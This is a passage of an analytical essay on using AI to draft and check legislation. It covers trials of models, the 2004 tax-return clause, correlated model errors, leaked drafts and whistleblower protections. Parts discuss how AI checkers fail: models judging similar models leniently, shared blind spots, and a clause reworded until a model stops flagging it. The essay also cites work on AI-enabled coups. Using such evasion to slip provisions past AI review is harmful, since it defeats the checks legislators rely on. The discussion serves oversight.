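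Some of what drafters know fits the definition. Several of Oei and Osofsky's interviewees said tax statutes have a distinct style, but some struggled to describe it when pressed. Gluck and Bressman found drafters who followed some of the courts' rules of interpretation without knowing them as rules. Hussey's colleagues said he could tell how a change in one part of the Code would affect other parts. He could no doubt have explained any single case, but he probably could not have written down how he knew where to look.

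A lot of other expertise is only hard to access, such as what federal agencies know that drafters need. *Legislating in the Shadows* (Walker 2017) describes how agencies confidentially advise congressional staff about bills that would needlessly disrupt existing law. An agency lawyer who knows that a new definition would break a payment system can say so in one sentence, but people outside the office may never see it.

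The Jamaica Gleaner's *Drafting law in the age of AI* (2026) reports that AI could relieve the Caribbean's chronic shortage of drafters, but laws there are not readily available online.

A drafter's tacit knowledge may often be easier for AI to acquire than the information a drafter is given in private. Language models learn from examples and don't need anyone to state the rules, so they can pick up a style that its own practitioners cannot describe. Drafters also learn by copying. The tax code contains the spelling "thru" in many places because Hussey liked it, and his successors kept using it after he left. A model trained on the Code would probably copy it too. But it would not have an agency's private warning, or know what two senators agreed to leave vague, unless somebody put that information into the prompt.

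### What the trials of AI show

Early judgments of AI drafting were negative. In *Bots in Congress*, Schuman, Harris and Graves (2023) expected AI to help with speeches and letters but not, in the near term, with bills, where even the difference between "shall" and "may" matters. Hill's *Legislation for AI Legislation with AI*, a trained drafter's early test of ChatGPT, has a section headed "Not up to the task yet." Some experts still hold this view. Schuman told Politico in August 2026 that AI can't draft legislation anyone would want to enact, according to The Next Web. A month later, Rabanos and Spaić called commercial models impressive with private legal documents but limited at drafting law.

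The published trials give this view only partial support, because few of them tested the writing of statutes and many used models that are now old. The trial closest to Hussey's method was by Roy Lee, who drafts laws for Guernsey and described it in the same issue of the Commonwealth Association of Legislative Counsel's journal. In early 2024, Lee asked a model to draft a law banning XL Bully dogs. The draft looked credible and he found no obvious errors, but it bothered him that he could check only what the model had written and had no way to see what it had left out.

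So Lee stopped asking for drafts. He told 12 models, all from 2024, that he needed to write a law setting up citizens' assemblies to advise on climate policy, and asked what questions he would have to settle first. Then he asked each model whether it had missed anything. Together they raised 71 topics that he thought might deserve a provision. Claude Sonnet 3.5 raised the most, 42, and Grok 2 the fewest, 25. When he repeated the test with 11 models and a new sales tax, Claude Sonnet 3.5 raised 52 of 71 topics and Perplexity AI Pro raised 17. He recommended pooling the answers of several models.

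These scores show that the models differed a lot, but not how much of an expert's full list they covered. The 71 topics came from the models, so a question they all missed does not lower any score. Lee also decided alone which topics mattered, and did not compile a second list by ordinary research for comparison. He says that a less experienced drafter might struggle to repeat the exercise, since sorting the answers took skill. Like Polanyi's witness, he recognized the right questions once he saw them.

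Other trials suggest that models handle form better than legal or political context. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), models took the written exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal, which rules on disputes over public contracts. The examiners praised their style and language, but every model scored zero for its use of legal provisions, even with earlier cases to draw on. Those zeros may be unreliable, because another model, GPT-4o, assigned them, and the paper's title describes such grading as bad. The exam also tested writing a judgment, which is a different skill from writing a statute.

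*Evaluating the Role of Large Language Models in Legal Practice in India* (2025) compared lawyers with models at drafting consumer complaints. Claude 3, a model from 2024, wrote better complaints than the other models tested, but the evaluators still praised the lawyers for framing the case strategically and anticipating the other side's defenses. Hussey needed a similar kind of foresight because his readers would look for loopholes.

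Two trials from 2026 dealt with real bills. George Mason University's *The Potential Role of AI in Legislative Research and Drafting* (2026) summarizes an experiment in which Richard Beutel and Art Nicewick had ChatGPT and Grok analyze a defense procurement bill and suggest improvements. The summary does not give the versions used. A panel that included members of the Senate Armed Services Committee found the models' summaries and comparisons helpful. The models also helped identify gaps in the bill and foresee problems in carrying it out, which is part of what Hussey's questions did. They were less good at identifying what different interests wanted, and could not always identify the limits of their knowledge.

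The second trial, *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026), compared models' reasoning about 15 Romanian bills with the official reasons for them. The leading models averaged above 4.6 out of 5 for closeness in meaning. All the models did adequately on bills that followed a familiar template but struggled with those that arose from unusual political circumstances. The averages are rough because the sample was small and another model did the scoring. But the pattern makes sense if a model can infer the usual reasons for a routine bill but has to guess at the private bargain behind an unusual one.

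Drafting offices have mostly begun with narrower jobs. New Zealand's Parliamentary Counsel Office, which drafts the country's laws, tested whether AI could write the notes that explain each clause of a bill. Catalyst's *NZ Parliamentary Counsel Office explores legislative drafting with AI*, an account by one of the contractors, says the results were disappointing when the team submitted whole bills, especially long ones, but improved when the model took one clause at a time. The team also tried larger models, which gave better answers but raised the worry that drafters would trust them too much. It eventually trained a small model on 200 examples of New Zealand legislation.

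Apolitical's *New Zealand testing whether AI can draft plain language summaries* points out that explaining an amendment means working through the change against the existing law, so the trial was a fair test of one part of a drafter's knowledge, though not of deciding what the law should say. The largest model tested had 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training), so the trial did not cover the strongest models available. Australia's federal drafting office, the Office of Parliamentary Counsel, reported in its *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government* (2026) that it was trialling AI too. Italy's Chamber of Deputies is backing a tool that checks bills against drafting standards, according to Tech Policy Press' *Governments are using AI to draft legislation. What could possibly go wrong?*.

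None of these trials had a leading model from late 2026 draft a whole bill for expert drafters to judge. Models have improved so quickly that a low score from 2024 is weak evidence of what one can do now. The findings about missing context should last longer, because a more capable model still can't read a conversation nobody recorded.

### Making the model ask first

The obvious reply to the $1,000 example is that the aide used the chatbot badly. The aide could have told it to ask about every open policy choice and wait for the answers before drafting the bill. Lee's 2024 models could already list such questions, and a current model would very likely ask whether the credit should be refundable. A legislature could build that instruction into its own software, so that even a hurried aide would have to answer the questions before seeing any text.

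This reply is right about much of what goes wrong. A single prompt skips the questions, the comparison of instruments and the report on consequences, and a model can help with all of them. Kohler goes further and rates the best models as equal to a seasoned colleague in creativity and insight, though he would leave the decisions to people. Sanders and Schneier (2025), in *AI Will Write Complex Laws*, expect AI to help legislators write more intricate laws and so control the executive more closely. If they are right, a member with a chatbot could settle details that Congress now leaves to agencies.

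But somebody has to settle them. Lee's pooled answers became 65 questions about citizens' assemblies, from the minimum age of members to what happens when an assembly's advice conflicts with existing law. He calls them "tips of the iceberg," since answering one can take considerable thought and consultation. A model can suggest an answer to each, and an aide may accept all 65 within an hour. The draft would then rest on choices that someone had technically approved, which is not much better than leaving them to the model.

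Hussey could also refuse to write anything until the staff had worked out what they wanted, and they could not easily take the job elsewhere. A chatbot that keeps asking questions is easier to get around, because the aide can tell it to stop or open a different one. A legislature could block this in its own software, but that would not stop a lobbyist or an impatient aide from using another product.

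Drafters also learn less about a subject when a model prepares their questions, however good the questions are. Lee's checklist took about two working days, whereas he had once spent about six weeks reading to prepare a similar list for a postal law. He was pleased with the time saved, but admitted that despite having an impressive list he was "not much wiser than when I started," because he had not read the research papers and foreign statutes that would have taught him the subject. A drafter who had done that reading could explain the law to a member afterward without having to go back and ask the model.

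## Finding mistakes and hidden provisions before the vote

Even a drafter who knows the subject well can make mistakes, and other people may add to a bill after the drafter has finished. Legislatures depend on later readers to find these mistakes, as well as provisions that members would reject if they knew about them. It can be enough for one person to read the right paragraph and know why it is a problem, even without understanding the whole bill.

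### How people check a bill

Legislative counsel check that the text is legally sound, including that each citation leads to the right law and that the new wording doesn't conflict with the old. The Next Web quotes Ari Hershowitz, a lawyer and technologist who has worked with the House office, calling incorrect citations "a guaranteed way of introducing thousands of bugs into our legal system." But counsel work for the client who brings them the text, so they mainly check whether the words do what that client wants. A provision that most members would oppose can pass this check. Counsel also can't correct text that isn't sent to them for legal review, such as a bill on the "formatting only" track.

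Another check compares the bill with current law. Tom Graves, then a Republican congressman from Georgia, complained in Roll Call's *Confused by Congress bills* (2019) that a single "strike this" line could remove 100 pages of law without members knowing what was on them. A House rule from 1929, the Ramseyer Rule, requires committees to show how each bill they approve would change existing law. *Executing United States Bills into Law* (Mador-Haim and Hershowitz, 2023) reports that for a large bill, committee experts once spent weeks applying thousands of amendments to hundreds of statutes. The rule applies when a bill leaves committee, so it offers less protection against text that leaders and staff add later.

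People also read more suspiciously when they have something to gain from finding a problem. Staff for the minority party can embarrass the majority by exposing a bad clause in its bill. Committees also guard their subjects against other committees, even those run by the same party. In November 2004, readers with each of these motives found the same paragraph in a bill on the same day.

### The tax-return clause of 2004

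At 6 a.m. on Saturday, November 20, 2004, members of Congress received a $388 billion bill that they were to vote on that day. It combined nine of the year's spending bills and, with its explanatory text, ran to more than 3,646 pages. At a minute a page, one person would have needed about 61 hours to read it.

Kent Conrad of North Dakota, the senior Democrat on the Senate Budget Committee, asked his staff to divide the bill by area of expertise. According to his statement in the Congressional Record (2004), Steve Bailey, his tax counsel on the committee, was reading the part that funded the Treasury and Transportation departments when he came to section 222. Bailey had worked on tax issues for more than 20 years and immediately saw that the section was a serious problem.

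The 60-word section appeared on page 1,162, according to the Center for Effective Government's *Tax Provision Holds Up Spending Bill* (2004). It required the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) to give access to its facilities and "any tax returns or return information contained therein" to "agents" chosen by the chairmen of the House and Senate appropriations committees, which write the spending bills. The section applied "notwithstanding any other provision of law governing the disclosure" of returns, so it overrode the privacy protections that would otherwise have bound the agents. Congress had adopted severe penalties for misusing tax returns after the Nixon administration searched them for material on its enemies.

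Conrad took Bailey's discovery to the Senate floor. Two days later The Washington Times (2004) credited his aide as the first to point out what the clause would do, as did the Los Angeles Times' *'Honest Mistakes' or 'Beyond the Pale'?*. But according to the Senate Finance Committee's memo to reporters, *Finance Committee Jurisdiction Over Tax Issues* (2004), the committee's Republican staff found the clause on their own that Saturday morning. They and their Democratic colleagues spent the day trying to remove it but "were rebuffed" until more senators became involved.

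Both chambers passed the bill that day with the clause still in it. The Senate also approved two measures to undo the clause. One was an amendment to a resolution correcting errors in the bill. The amendment's whole text was an instruction to strike section 222, as the U.S. Senate's *H. Con. Res. 528* (2004) records. The other, summarized in GovInfo's *A joint resolution to make a correction* (2004), would have left the clause in place but without legal force. Republican leaders promised to keep the bill from the president until the House had acted too. The House expected to vote the following Wednesday but did not until December 6, when it agreed to the Senate's amendment 381 to 0, according to the official actions listed by LegiList.

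The clause began with Richard Efford, an aide with 19 years on the House Appropriations Committee, who wanted to visit IRS centers to see how the agency was spending its money. The agency objected that he might glimpse someone's return on a screen. He told The Washington Post, in a story NBC News Clone reproduced as *Aide takes blame for tax return provision*, that he then asked the agency for wording to solve the problem. He put its answer into the bill with only a word or two changed. He had worked until four in the morning two days before the vote, and he told no elected official about the clause until it was too late to change it.

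The agency's staff had been rushed as well. The IRS commissioner wrote in a letter to Conrad that the staff had meant to copy the access that the tax-writing committees already had (Everson, 2004, *Everson Explains IRS Role in Drafting Disclosure Provision in Omnibus Bill*). They left out the protections that came with it. They also believed that House legislative counsel would perfect the language or that someone else would vet it. But Efford, the committee's aide, was relying on the agency, reassured that the wording came from the IRS.

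Other appropriations aides from both parties knew about the provision and thought it was routine. But one Senate Democratic aide warned in an email that "a naive reading" might let staff look up a brother-in-law's tax return "for grins." The negotiators responded by explaining the intended purpose in the report that accompanied the bill, without changing the clause.

Because these aides knew what the clause was for, they could easily miss what else it allowed. Bailey and the Finance Committee staff had taken no part in negotiating it, and they knew the law it would override. Their expertise and not having negotiated the deal probably mattered at least as much as party rivalry, since Democrats on the appropriations side had let the clause through.

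Rivalry between committees also gave the Finance staff a motive. Chuck Grassley, their Republican chairman, used the episode to warn colleagues against writing tax provisions without his committee. He also cited a military charity that the Armed Services Committee had tried to create. His staff had to repair the text because the charity, as drafted, could not have worked under the tax code.

Bill Frist, the Republican leader of the Senate, told CBS that the process had worked, because staff from both parties had read the bill and found the sentence. But in an interview quoted by The New York Sun's *Solons Scramble to Un-Legislate Mystery Tax Law*, John McCain, a fellow Republican, wondered what else in the bill had gone unnoticed. Finding one sentence doesn't settle that question, because clauses that nobody notices don't get reported. Members have had similar surprises since, including in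 2025.

### What software can already check

The best-tested software in this area is the House's Comparative Print Suite, which staff have used since October 2022 to compare bills with current law. Its developers first studied 284,094 amending phrases in bills from 2005 to 2018. A vocabulary of 130 words covered 97.3% of those phrases, so the developers could write a formal grammar instead of relying on a model that predicts likely text.

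The program looks for phrases such as "is amended" and separates the citation from the instruction that follows. It then retrieves the relevant law, makes the change and reports any instruction it couldn't carry out. If a bill strikes the word "President" from a section where it appears twice, the program warns of a possible mistake, because a drafter who wanted to remove both would normally write "each place it appears."

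Mador-Haim and Hershowitz, who worked on the system, ran it on bills from the 2021–2022 Congress. It parsed 94.5% of 194,151 amendments and carried out 69% of them from start to finish. In another 12%, it could not find the cited law, mostly because its database was incomplete. In 11%, the law's text did not match the text the amendment referred to, which can mean faulty data or a drafter's mistake. The program identified the remaining amendments, almost a third, which a person still had to handle.

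In the Office of the Clerk's *Comparative Print Project* (2020), a committee lawyer reported that an early version of the Comparative Print Suite took ten seconds to produce a comparison that had taken 45 minutes by hand. All House staff can now use the Suite to compare two versions of a bill, which can expose a late addition. More than 400 who have taken a course can also compare a bill with current law, according to the Office of the Clerk's *Comparative Print Suite* (2026), and more than 70 staff in Senate offices are taking part in a pilot.

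But the Suite's comparison with current law would probably not have caught section 222. The clause overrode the privacy law with the word "notwithstanding" instead of amending its text, so the program would have had no change to display.

A language model can search for this kind of effect because it doesn't depend on a fixed phrase. *What Is the Law?* (Surani et al., 2025) presents STARA, a system that Stanford University researchers built to go through a body of law provision by provision, with the surrounding context, and pick out those that match a description. San Francisco's city attorney used it to find the reports that city law required officials to write, some of which no longer served a purpose. A drafter could use a similar search to find every statute that relies on a definition before changing it. A lawyer can check the results fairly easily by opening each provision the search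 returns, but provisions it wrongly leaves out are harder to notice.

Other software looks for flaws in a bill's structure. *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, 2025) treats a bill's definitions as a network. If the definition of "deployer" uses the word "individual," an arrow runs from one term to the other. A loop of arrows means the definitions are circular. The paper reports a loop of three definitions in the AI Civil Rights Act of 2024, a Senate bill. Some loops need only a small clarification, but others may leave a term ambiguous enough to create a loophole.

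The same network shows which terms rely on many others, so staff can check those more carefully. It can't show whether a definition reflects what the sponsor wanted. If a bill defined "state" as the fifty states but the sponsor had meant to include Washington DC, the network would show no loop or any other sign of a problem.

### The Congressional Research Service test

AI performed poorly at summarizing bills in a test by the Congressional Research Service, which writes the official summaries. In June 2026 its director, Karen Donfried, told a House committee that the Service had tried six AI models on about 1,000 bills. FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI, but less than 3% of results met* (2026) reports that the Service judged the output on accuracy, coherence, relevance and objectivity. Fewer than 90 of about 3,000 summaries met its standards.

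This result is hard to interpret. The Service has reported a single pass rate, which doesn't separate summaries that misstated a bill from those that were badly organized or emphasized the wrong points. Donfried also gave no comparable figure for analysts' first drafts. The models did not produce summaries the Service was willing to publish, but we can't tell from the test how often they would have missed an important provision.

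The models were also old, and probably not the best available at the time. *Mix and Match*, in First Branch Forecast, a newsletter about Congress, notes that Donfried's written testimony places the tests in fiscal 2024, which ended that September. FedScoop describes testing over two years. The newsletter adds that the Service used free versions of popular products, and asks whether newer ones would do better, which is very likely.

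A better model might still fail if the Service gave it only the bill. Donfried explained that a summary has to cover both what a bill does and how it would change the law. A model can't reliably describe that change without the older statute. New Zealand's drafting office found that models explained bills better when they took one clause at a time. A fair test of AI in late 2026 would give a leading model the existing law and have it work through the bill in parts. In fiscal 2027, which began in October, the Service plans to compare ChatGPT, Claude, Google AI, Perplexity and Microsoft Copilot.

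How accurate a tool needs to be also depends on its use. In testimony to House appropriators, Wilson (2026) called for a smarter way to evaluate large technology investments and disputed a remark by Robert Newlen, the acting Librarian of Congress, whose institution includes the Service, that it could not tolerate a single hallucination. For an official summary, Newlen has a point, because many readers will rely on it without opening the bill. A tool that looks for suspicious clauses can make more mistakes and still be useful. If it had flagged twenty provisions in the 2004 bill and nineteen had proved harmless, a tax lawyer could have dismissed those nineteen in an hour or so and still caught section 222.

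Many bills don't get a summary in time for it to be useful. The Service has 12 people to write them, and FedScoop reported in May 2026 that members had introduced more than 14,000 bills in the current Congress. In *Fiscal 2027 Budget Request* (2026), Newlen called bill summaries the Library's top priority for AI. For now, the Service wants to use AI to speed up smaller parts of the work. In the Committee on House Administration's *Top Takeaways from Full Committee Hearing on the Congressional Research Service*, Donfried gives the example of a tool that would identify bills going to the floor so that analysts could summarize those first.

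### The arithmetic of independent checks

Even if an AI reader were much better than any one person at finding flaws, it might not be better than several people. Suppose *n* people each have a probability *p* of finding a flaw, and their results are independent, meaning that knowing whether one person found it doesn't help you predict whether another did. The probability that they all miss it is then (1 − *p*)^*n*.

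If five aides each independently have a 30% chance of noticing a bad clause, the chance that all five miss it is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. A model that finds 90% of flaws would do better than the five aides, missing 10%. Seven such aides would do better than the model, missing about 8%.

Now suppose that five offices each use this model on the same text. If it overlooks a clause for one office, it will probably overlook it for the others, so the chance that all five miss a flaw stays at about 10%. If their misses were independent, that chance would be 1 in 100,000.

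People aren't fully independent either, as the appropriations aides showed in 2004. Let *c* be the probability that all the readers approach a flaw in the same way, so that they either all find it or all miss it. The rest of the time they are independent. The probability that everyone misses the flaw is then

*c*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*)^*n*.

With *c* at 0.6, the five aides would miss 0.6 × 0.7 plus 0.4 × 0.17, or about 49%, of all flaws, nearly three times as many as five independent readers would. The table compares these cases and adds two in which people and the model both read the bill. The table assumes that the people's mistakes are unrelated to the model's.

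| Who reads the clause | Chance that everyone misses it |
|---|---|
| One aide who finds 30% of flaws | 70% |
| Five such aides, independent | 17% |
| Five such aides, *c* = 0.6 | 49% |
| One model that finds 90% of flaws | 10% |
| Five offices using that model | about 10% |
| The model and five independent aides | 1.7% |
| The model and five aides, *c* = 0.6 | 4.9% |

These inputs are illustrations. Nobody has measured how often congressional staff notice a flaw in a bill, though a legislature could find out by planting known errors in old bills and asking staff and models to find them. Real readers also divide the work. Conrad's aides each took the sections they knew, so many pages may have had only one reader in his office. For those pages, the fair comparison is between one person and one model, and the model could do much better.

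In the example, adding the model to the five independent aides cuts the miss rate from 17% to 1.7%, while replacing the aides with it cuts the rate only to 10%. The rate could also fall between 1.7% and 10% if the aides check the bill less carefully because they trust the model. If each aide's chance of finding a flaw fell from 30% to 5%, the combined miss rate would be 7.7%. That is not much better than using the model alone, even though the bill would appear to have been checked six times.

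The formula also leaves out false alarms. If a model wrongly flags 5% of a bill's 2,000 provisions, staff have 100 false alarms to check, perhaps on the afternoon of the vote. Someone must know enough to pick out the serious problem among them. In 2004 an aide did raise the problem with section 222, but the negotiators treated it as something that only needed explaining.

### When models make the same mistakes

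Using several different models would help if they missed different things. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, with data on more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company or with a similar design tended to share more errors. The more accurate models also had highly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies.

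This research doesn't provide a value for *c* in the formula. The 60% figure covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it doesn't show how often one model would catch what the other missed. The questions were not about legislation, and the models are more than a year old. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that models from two companies provide two independent checks.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel and colleagues (2025) found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, and that models' mistakes were becoming more alike as the models became more capable. If the same holds for legislation, a model checking a bill may be most lenient toward the kind of draft it would have written.

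The risk is greatest when one model drafts a bill, checks it and summarizes it. Suppose an aide asks for a program of grants to the states, and the model defines "state" as the fifty states. When the same model checks the draft, it may not flag that definition. Its summary accurately describes "grants to states," so a member who assumes that Washington DC is included has no reason to ask. The draft, the check and the summary agree, but their agreement adds almost no evidence that the bill does what the sponsor wanted.

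An office can reduce this risk by giving the bill but not the drafting conversation to a different model, which then has to interpret the words without knowing what the drafter meant. This would imitate part of what made Bailey useful, though two models might still share a gap in their knowledge of the law. A person who knows the subject can add a more independent check.

The same model can give different answers to different questions. The majority's staff might ask whether a bill carries out an agreement, the minority's staff what in it would anger voters, and the Finance Committee whether it affects tax law. The last two questions would very likely lead a current model to section 222. Five offices using one model can therefore catch more than one reader would, provided each reads for its own reasons and they don't all accept the same standard summary.

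There is a good case that AI could, for the first time, get every bill effectively read. A model could read all 3,646 pages soon after they arrived at 6 a.m., then start again whenever someone changed the text. A New Hampshire representative with no staff could have the same tool as a Senate committee. The human system has been less dependable by that standard. In 2004 the discovery depended on one tax lawyer being assigned the right section and on another committee's staff looking out for intrusions.

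The opposing worry is that legislatures will treat the model's success rate as a reason to drop the other readers. Each office might reasonably believe the model was a better reader than the aide it replaced. But if every office replaced its aides, the legislature would lose its variety of readers, who might each catch what another missed, and no single office would see that happening.

Relying on a single model would also help anyone who wanted to hide a provision, because they could privately test it on that model and reword it until the model no longer flagged it. The 90% success rate in the example would not apply to a clause reworded this way. Nobody working on the 2004 bill could have tested section 222 on Bailey beforehand without alerting him to it.

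## Warnings and leaks from people inside the process

Someone who finds a bad clause still has to get it changed. The staff who found the tax-return clause in 2004 worked for senators who were glad to raise it on the floor, but an aide whose boss wants a bad clause has a harder choice.

The mildest option is for an aide to tell the member in private that a provision will lose votes or fail in court. If the member agrees, nobody outside the office hears about it. This may well be the most common kind of warning, but it is difficult to study because a successful one leaves no trace in the bill. If the member disagrees, the aide can delay the draft by asking legislative counsel for another opinion. A committee staffer can mention the clause to their counterpart in the other party. An aide can also give the draft to a reporter or resign, though resigning warns others only if the aide explains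 why.

Leaking a draft takes less knowledge than talking a member out of a clause. To persuade the member, an aide has to understand the clause well enough to answer the member's arguments. An aide with a copy of the draft can leak it on suspicion alone, because people who read the published text can supply the expertise.

### The surveillance bill of 2003

The USA Patriot Act, which became law six weeks after the September 11, 2001, attacks, expanded the government's surveillance powers. A year later, members of Congress suspected that the Justice Department wanted more. At a hearing in October 2002, Senator Russ Feingold asked a department official which areas it was looking at, and she said she couldn't tell him. Senior Democratic staff on the Senate Judiciary Committee asked for months, and in the first week of February 2003 they were still being told that nobody was planning such a bill.

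On February 7, the Center for Public Integrity (2003), a nonprofit investigative newsroom, posted the full text of a draft bill written by Attorney General John Ashcroft's staff and dated January 9. People in Congress who had heard rumors of the bill called it "Patriot Act II." It would have created a DNA database of suspected terrorists and made it harder for the public to get information about detainees. It would also have let the government infer from people's conduct that they meant to give up their citizenship. An American could have lost citizenship this way for taking part in the lawful activities of a group the government had designated as terrorist.

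The department's lawyers knew the text, but accounts differ on who else had seen it. A PBS program obtained a routing sheet that seemed to show the department had sent copies to the Speaker of the House and the vice president on January 10. A department spokeswoman denied this and called the text "an early discussion draft." A spokesman for the House Judiciary Committee, which the president's party controlled, said the department had not shared its thoughts with the committee. Five days later, the Center for Public Integrity's commentary *Even in wartime, stealth and democracy do not mix* (2003) explained that the newsroom had posted the whole bill because practically nobody in Congress, in either party, had heard of it.

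Congress learned from the leak that the bill existed, which experts could not have discovered by reading published bills. The leak also gave Congress reason to doubt what the administration had been telling it.

It is less clear whether the leak stopped the bill. The administration never introduced it "in its entirety," according to SourceWatch's *Patriot Act II*. David Cole, a law professor who reviewed the draft for the Center, suspected that officials were waiting for a favorable moment, perhaps the start of a war, when Congress would have less chance to debate it. The Nation's *Patriot Act’s Big Brother* suggested the same and said the draft appeared to be in final form. The United States invaded Iraq six weeks after the leak, but the full bill did not follow. Publicity may have stopped it, or the department may never have decided to introduce it.

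At least one of the draft's ideas later became law. Section 405 would have made detention before trial the normal rule for people charged with terrorism offenses. Congress enacted a similar presumption in December 2004, as a small part of a large law reorganizing the intelligence agencies.

### Anthropic's draft of 2026

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had been circulating in Congress. The blog post *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a statement responding to the leak from Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team. Cimino said that federal policymakers had wanted to see what the company's policy proposals would look like as a bill, and that Anthropic had shared the resulting text with "a small number of congressional offices."

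The draft would have let the Commerce Department ask a federal court to block a dangerous AI model. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the risk had to be imminent and involve either more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. No other agency could have suspended a model. The draft would also have overridden (preempted) some state AI laws.

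Specialists soon found details that a short summary would probably have left out. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July. Anthropic's version had no licensing for the outside evaluators who would check AI models, so evaluators could certify themselves. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, noticed that the draft required the court to consider how blocking a model might harm the developer, users and the public, but not the harm of leaving the model available. Hashim also found points in the draft's favor, including better provisions on companies' security.

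Cimino conceded that the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and said the company would revise it to make clearer that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down a model. He mostly offered to discuss the other complaints further. He pointed out that the draft's risk thresholds came from California law, but thought it was probably time to look at them again.

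The leak very likely prompted this promise, since Cimino was answering critics of the leaked text. But the congressional offices that already had the draft might have asked for the same change in private. Mowshowitz's main objection was that Anthropic had offered Congress such a weak bill as a starting position, which he thought rewording a few clauses did not address. Outsiders would not normally learn of such an offer, because a company's private requests to Congress need not match its public statements.

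The people who could have known the text were the Anthropic staff who worked on it and the staff of the offices that received it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December that he had not read the document, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*. He said his team had gone beyond its task by producing a complete text, and that the preemption language was too broad. Members of Congress often have not read the bills that carry their names either.

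Cimino said only that someone had shared a version with the press. The source might have wanted to get a stronger law, help the FRONTIER Act, or embarrass Anthropic. The motive doesn't affect whether the critics' points about the text are right, since anyone can check them against the draft.

### Why leaders put up with leaks

Governments punish leaks far less often than they condemn them. Pozen (2013) counts roughly a dozen prosecutions for leaks to the media in the 96 years after Congress passed the Espionage Act, in *The Leaky Leviathan*, a study of national security secrets. The usual explanation is that leakers are hard to catch and that a trial might reveal more secrets. Pozen, a law professor, argues that senior officials also tolerate leaks because they benefit from them. Officials often disclose information anonymously with their superiors' approval, which he calls a "plant." Many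 other disclosures, which he calls "pleaks," fall somewhere between a leak and a plant. As long as some leaks are genuine, the public can't be sure which stories are plants.

The public also benefits from leaks, which can reveal abuses that official channels would hide. A slanted leak tends to prompt others that correct it. In 2003, for example, the routing sheet cast doubt on the Justice Department's description of the bill as an early draft.

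Pozen's evidence comes from the executive branch, so it only partly applies to Congress. Most draft bills are not classified, and leaking one is usually not a crime, so an aide who does it has more reason to fear losing their job than going to prison.

Sagar (2013), a political scientist's reply to Pozen, puts more weight on constraints, arguing that leaks continue largely because law, technology and public opinion make them hard to stop. Neither was writing about AI drafting, but their disagreement bears on it. If leaders put up with leaks only because they can't prevent them, they would presumably welcome a way to draft bills with fewer staff. But if they benefit from leaks, they have some reason to keep those staff involved. Pozen warns about what would happen if the government eliminated unauthorized disclosures: "All that would remain are plants." For draft bills, this would mean reporters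 got only the stories that leaders wanted published.

There is also a serious case against leaks. The person who leaks a draft chooses which document to release and when, often to win an argument already lost internally. Publishing the full text, as happened in both of these cases, prevents selective quotation, but the leaker still chooses the timing. Leaks can also damage negotiations. A negotiator may include a clause only to trade it away later, and once the draft is public, the clause looks like a sincere demand. Both the Justice Department and Anthropic said their texts were only for discussion, which was convenient for them but may have been true.

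Fear of leaks can also lead to more secrecy. Pozen cites research by Martin Linsky, who found that policymakers who expect leaks take precautions such as writing less down. Congressional leaders can respond by showing a draft to fewer people, and Curry found that they already withhold text from members for other reasons. AI would make this easier because leaders would need fewer people to write the bill.

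### How the law treats an aide who speaks up

Federal law protects executive branch employees who report lawbreaking, gross waste, abuse of authority or a danger to the public. Congress has not given its own staff the same protection. The Office of Congressional Workplace Rights' *Recommendations for Improvements to the Congressional Accountability Act* (2024) notes that even employees who take a concern to the responsible congressional committee lack it. The office, which administers employment law for the legislative branch, first recommended extending the protection to congressional staff in 1998. Government Executive (2024) reported that Eleanor Holmes Norton, the District of Columbia's nonvoting delegate, had reintroduced a bill to do so, but Congress had not acted by that December.

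The U.S. House of Representatives' *Legislative Branch Whistleblower Fact Sheet* lists some narrower protections for House staff. House rules forbid retaliation against anyone who gives truthful information to the House Ethics Committee, law enforcement or either of two offices that handle complaints about Congress. The House also restricts nondisclosure agreements that don't tell employees about their right to make certain disclosures. The rule against retaliation does not apply to the Senate, or to an aide who talks to a reporter or the other party.

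Giving aides the same rights as executive employees would help someone who discovered a bribe much more than someone who discovered a bad clause. The executive branch law generally excludes disputes over lawful policy decisions, and proposing a harmful law is usually legal. If a Justice Department lawyer leaked Patriot Act II because it went too far, the lawyer would probably have struggled to claim protection.

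An aide may therefore be better off taking a draft to a sympathetic member. The Constitution protects members from being sued or prosecuted over what they say in debate, so a member could read the draft aloud on the floor. The aide could still be fired if anyone worked out where the member got the draft.

### When fewer people handle the draft

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that the need for other people's cooperation has long limited abuses of power. A leader who wants to seize control illegally needs soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the government running. If enough of them refuse, the attempt fails, and a leader who expects this may never try. AI systems that could do the soldiers' and officials' work would remove the need for their cooperation.

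A weaker version of the argument about coups applies to legislation. Suppose a committee chair wants to slip a favor for a donor into a bill. The staff who request, write and explain the clause may each ask what it is for, and any of them could warn somebody. A chair who wrote the clause and its explanation with a chatbot could avoid most of these conversations.

To illustrate how much the size of the group might matter, suppose each person who sees the clause has a 2% chance of disclosing it, independently of the others. If 40 people see it, the chance that at least one discloses it is 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or about 55%. With five people, it is about 10%.

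Even that probably overstates the chance of a leak from a small group. The chair can choose the five most loyal people, and each of them will know that an investigation would have only five suspects. If this cuts each person's chance of disclosing the clause to 0.5%, the chance that any of them discloses it falls to about 2.5%. A chair with a chatbot may therefore get most of the benefit by removing only the people who are least likely to keep quiet.

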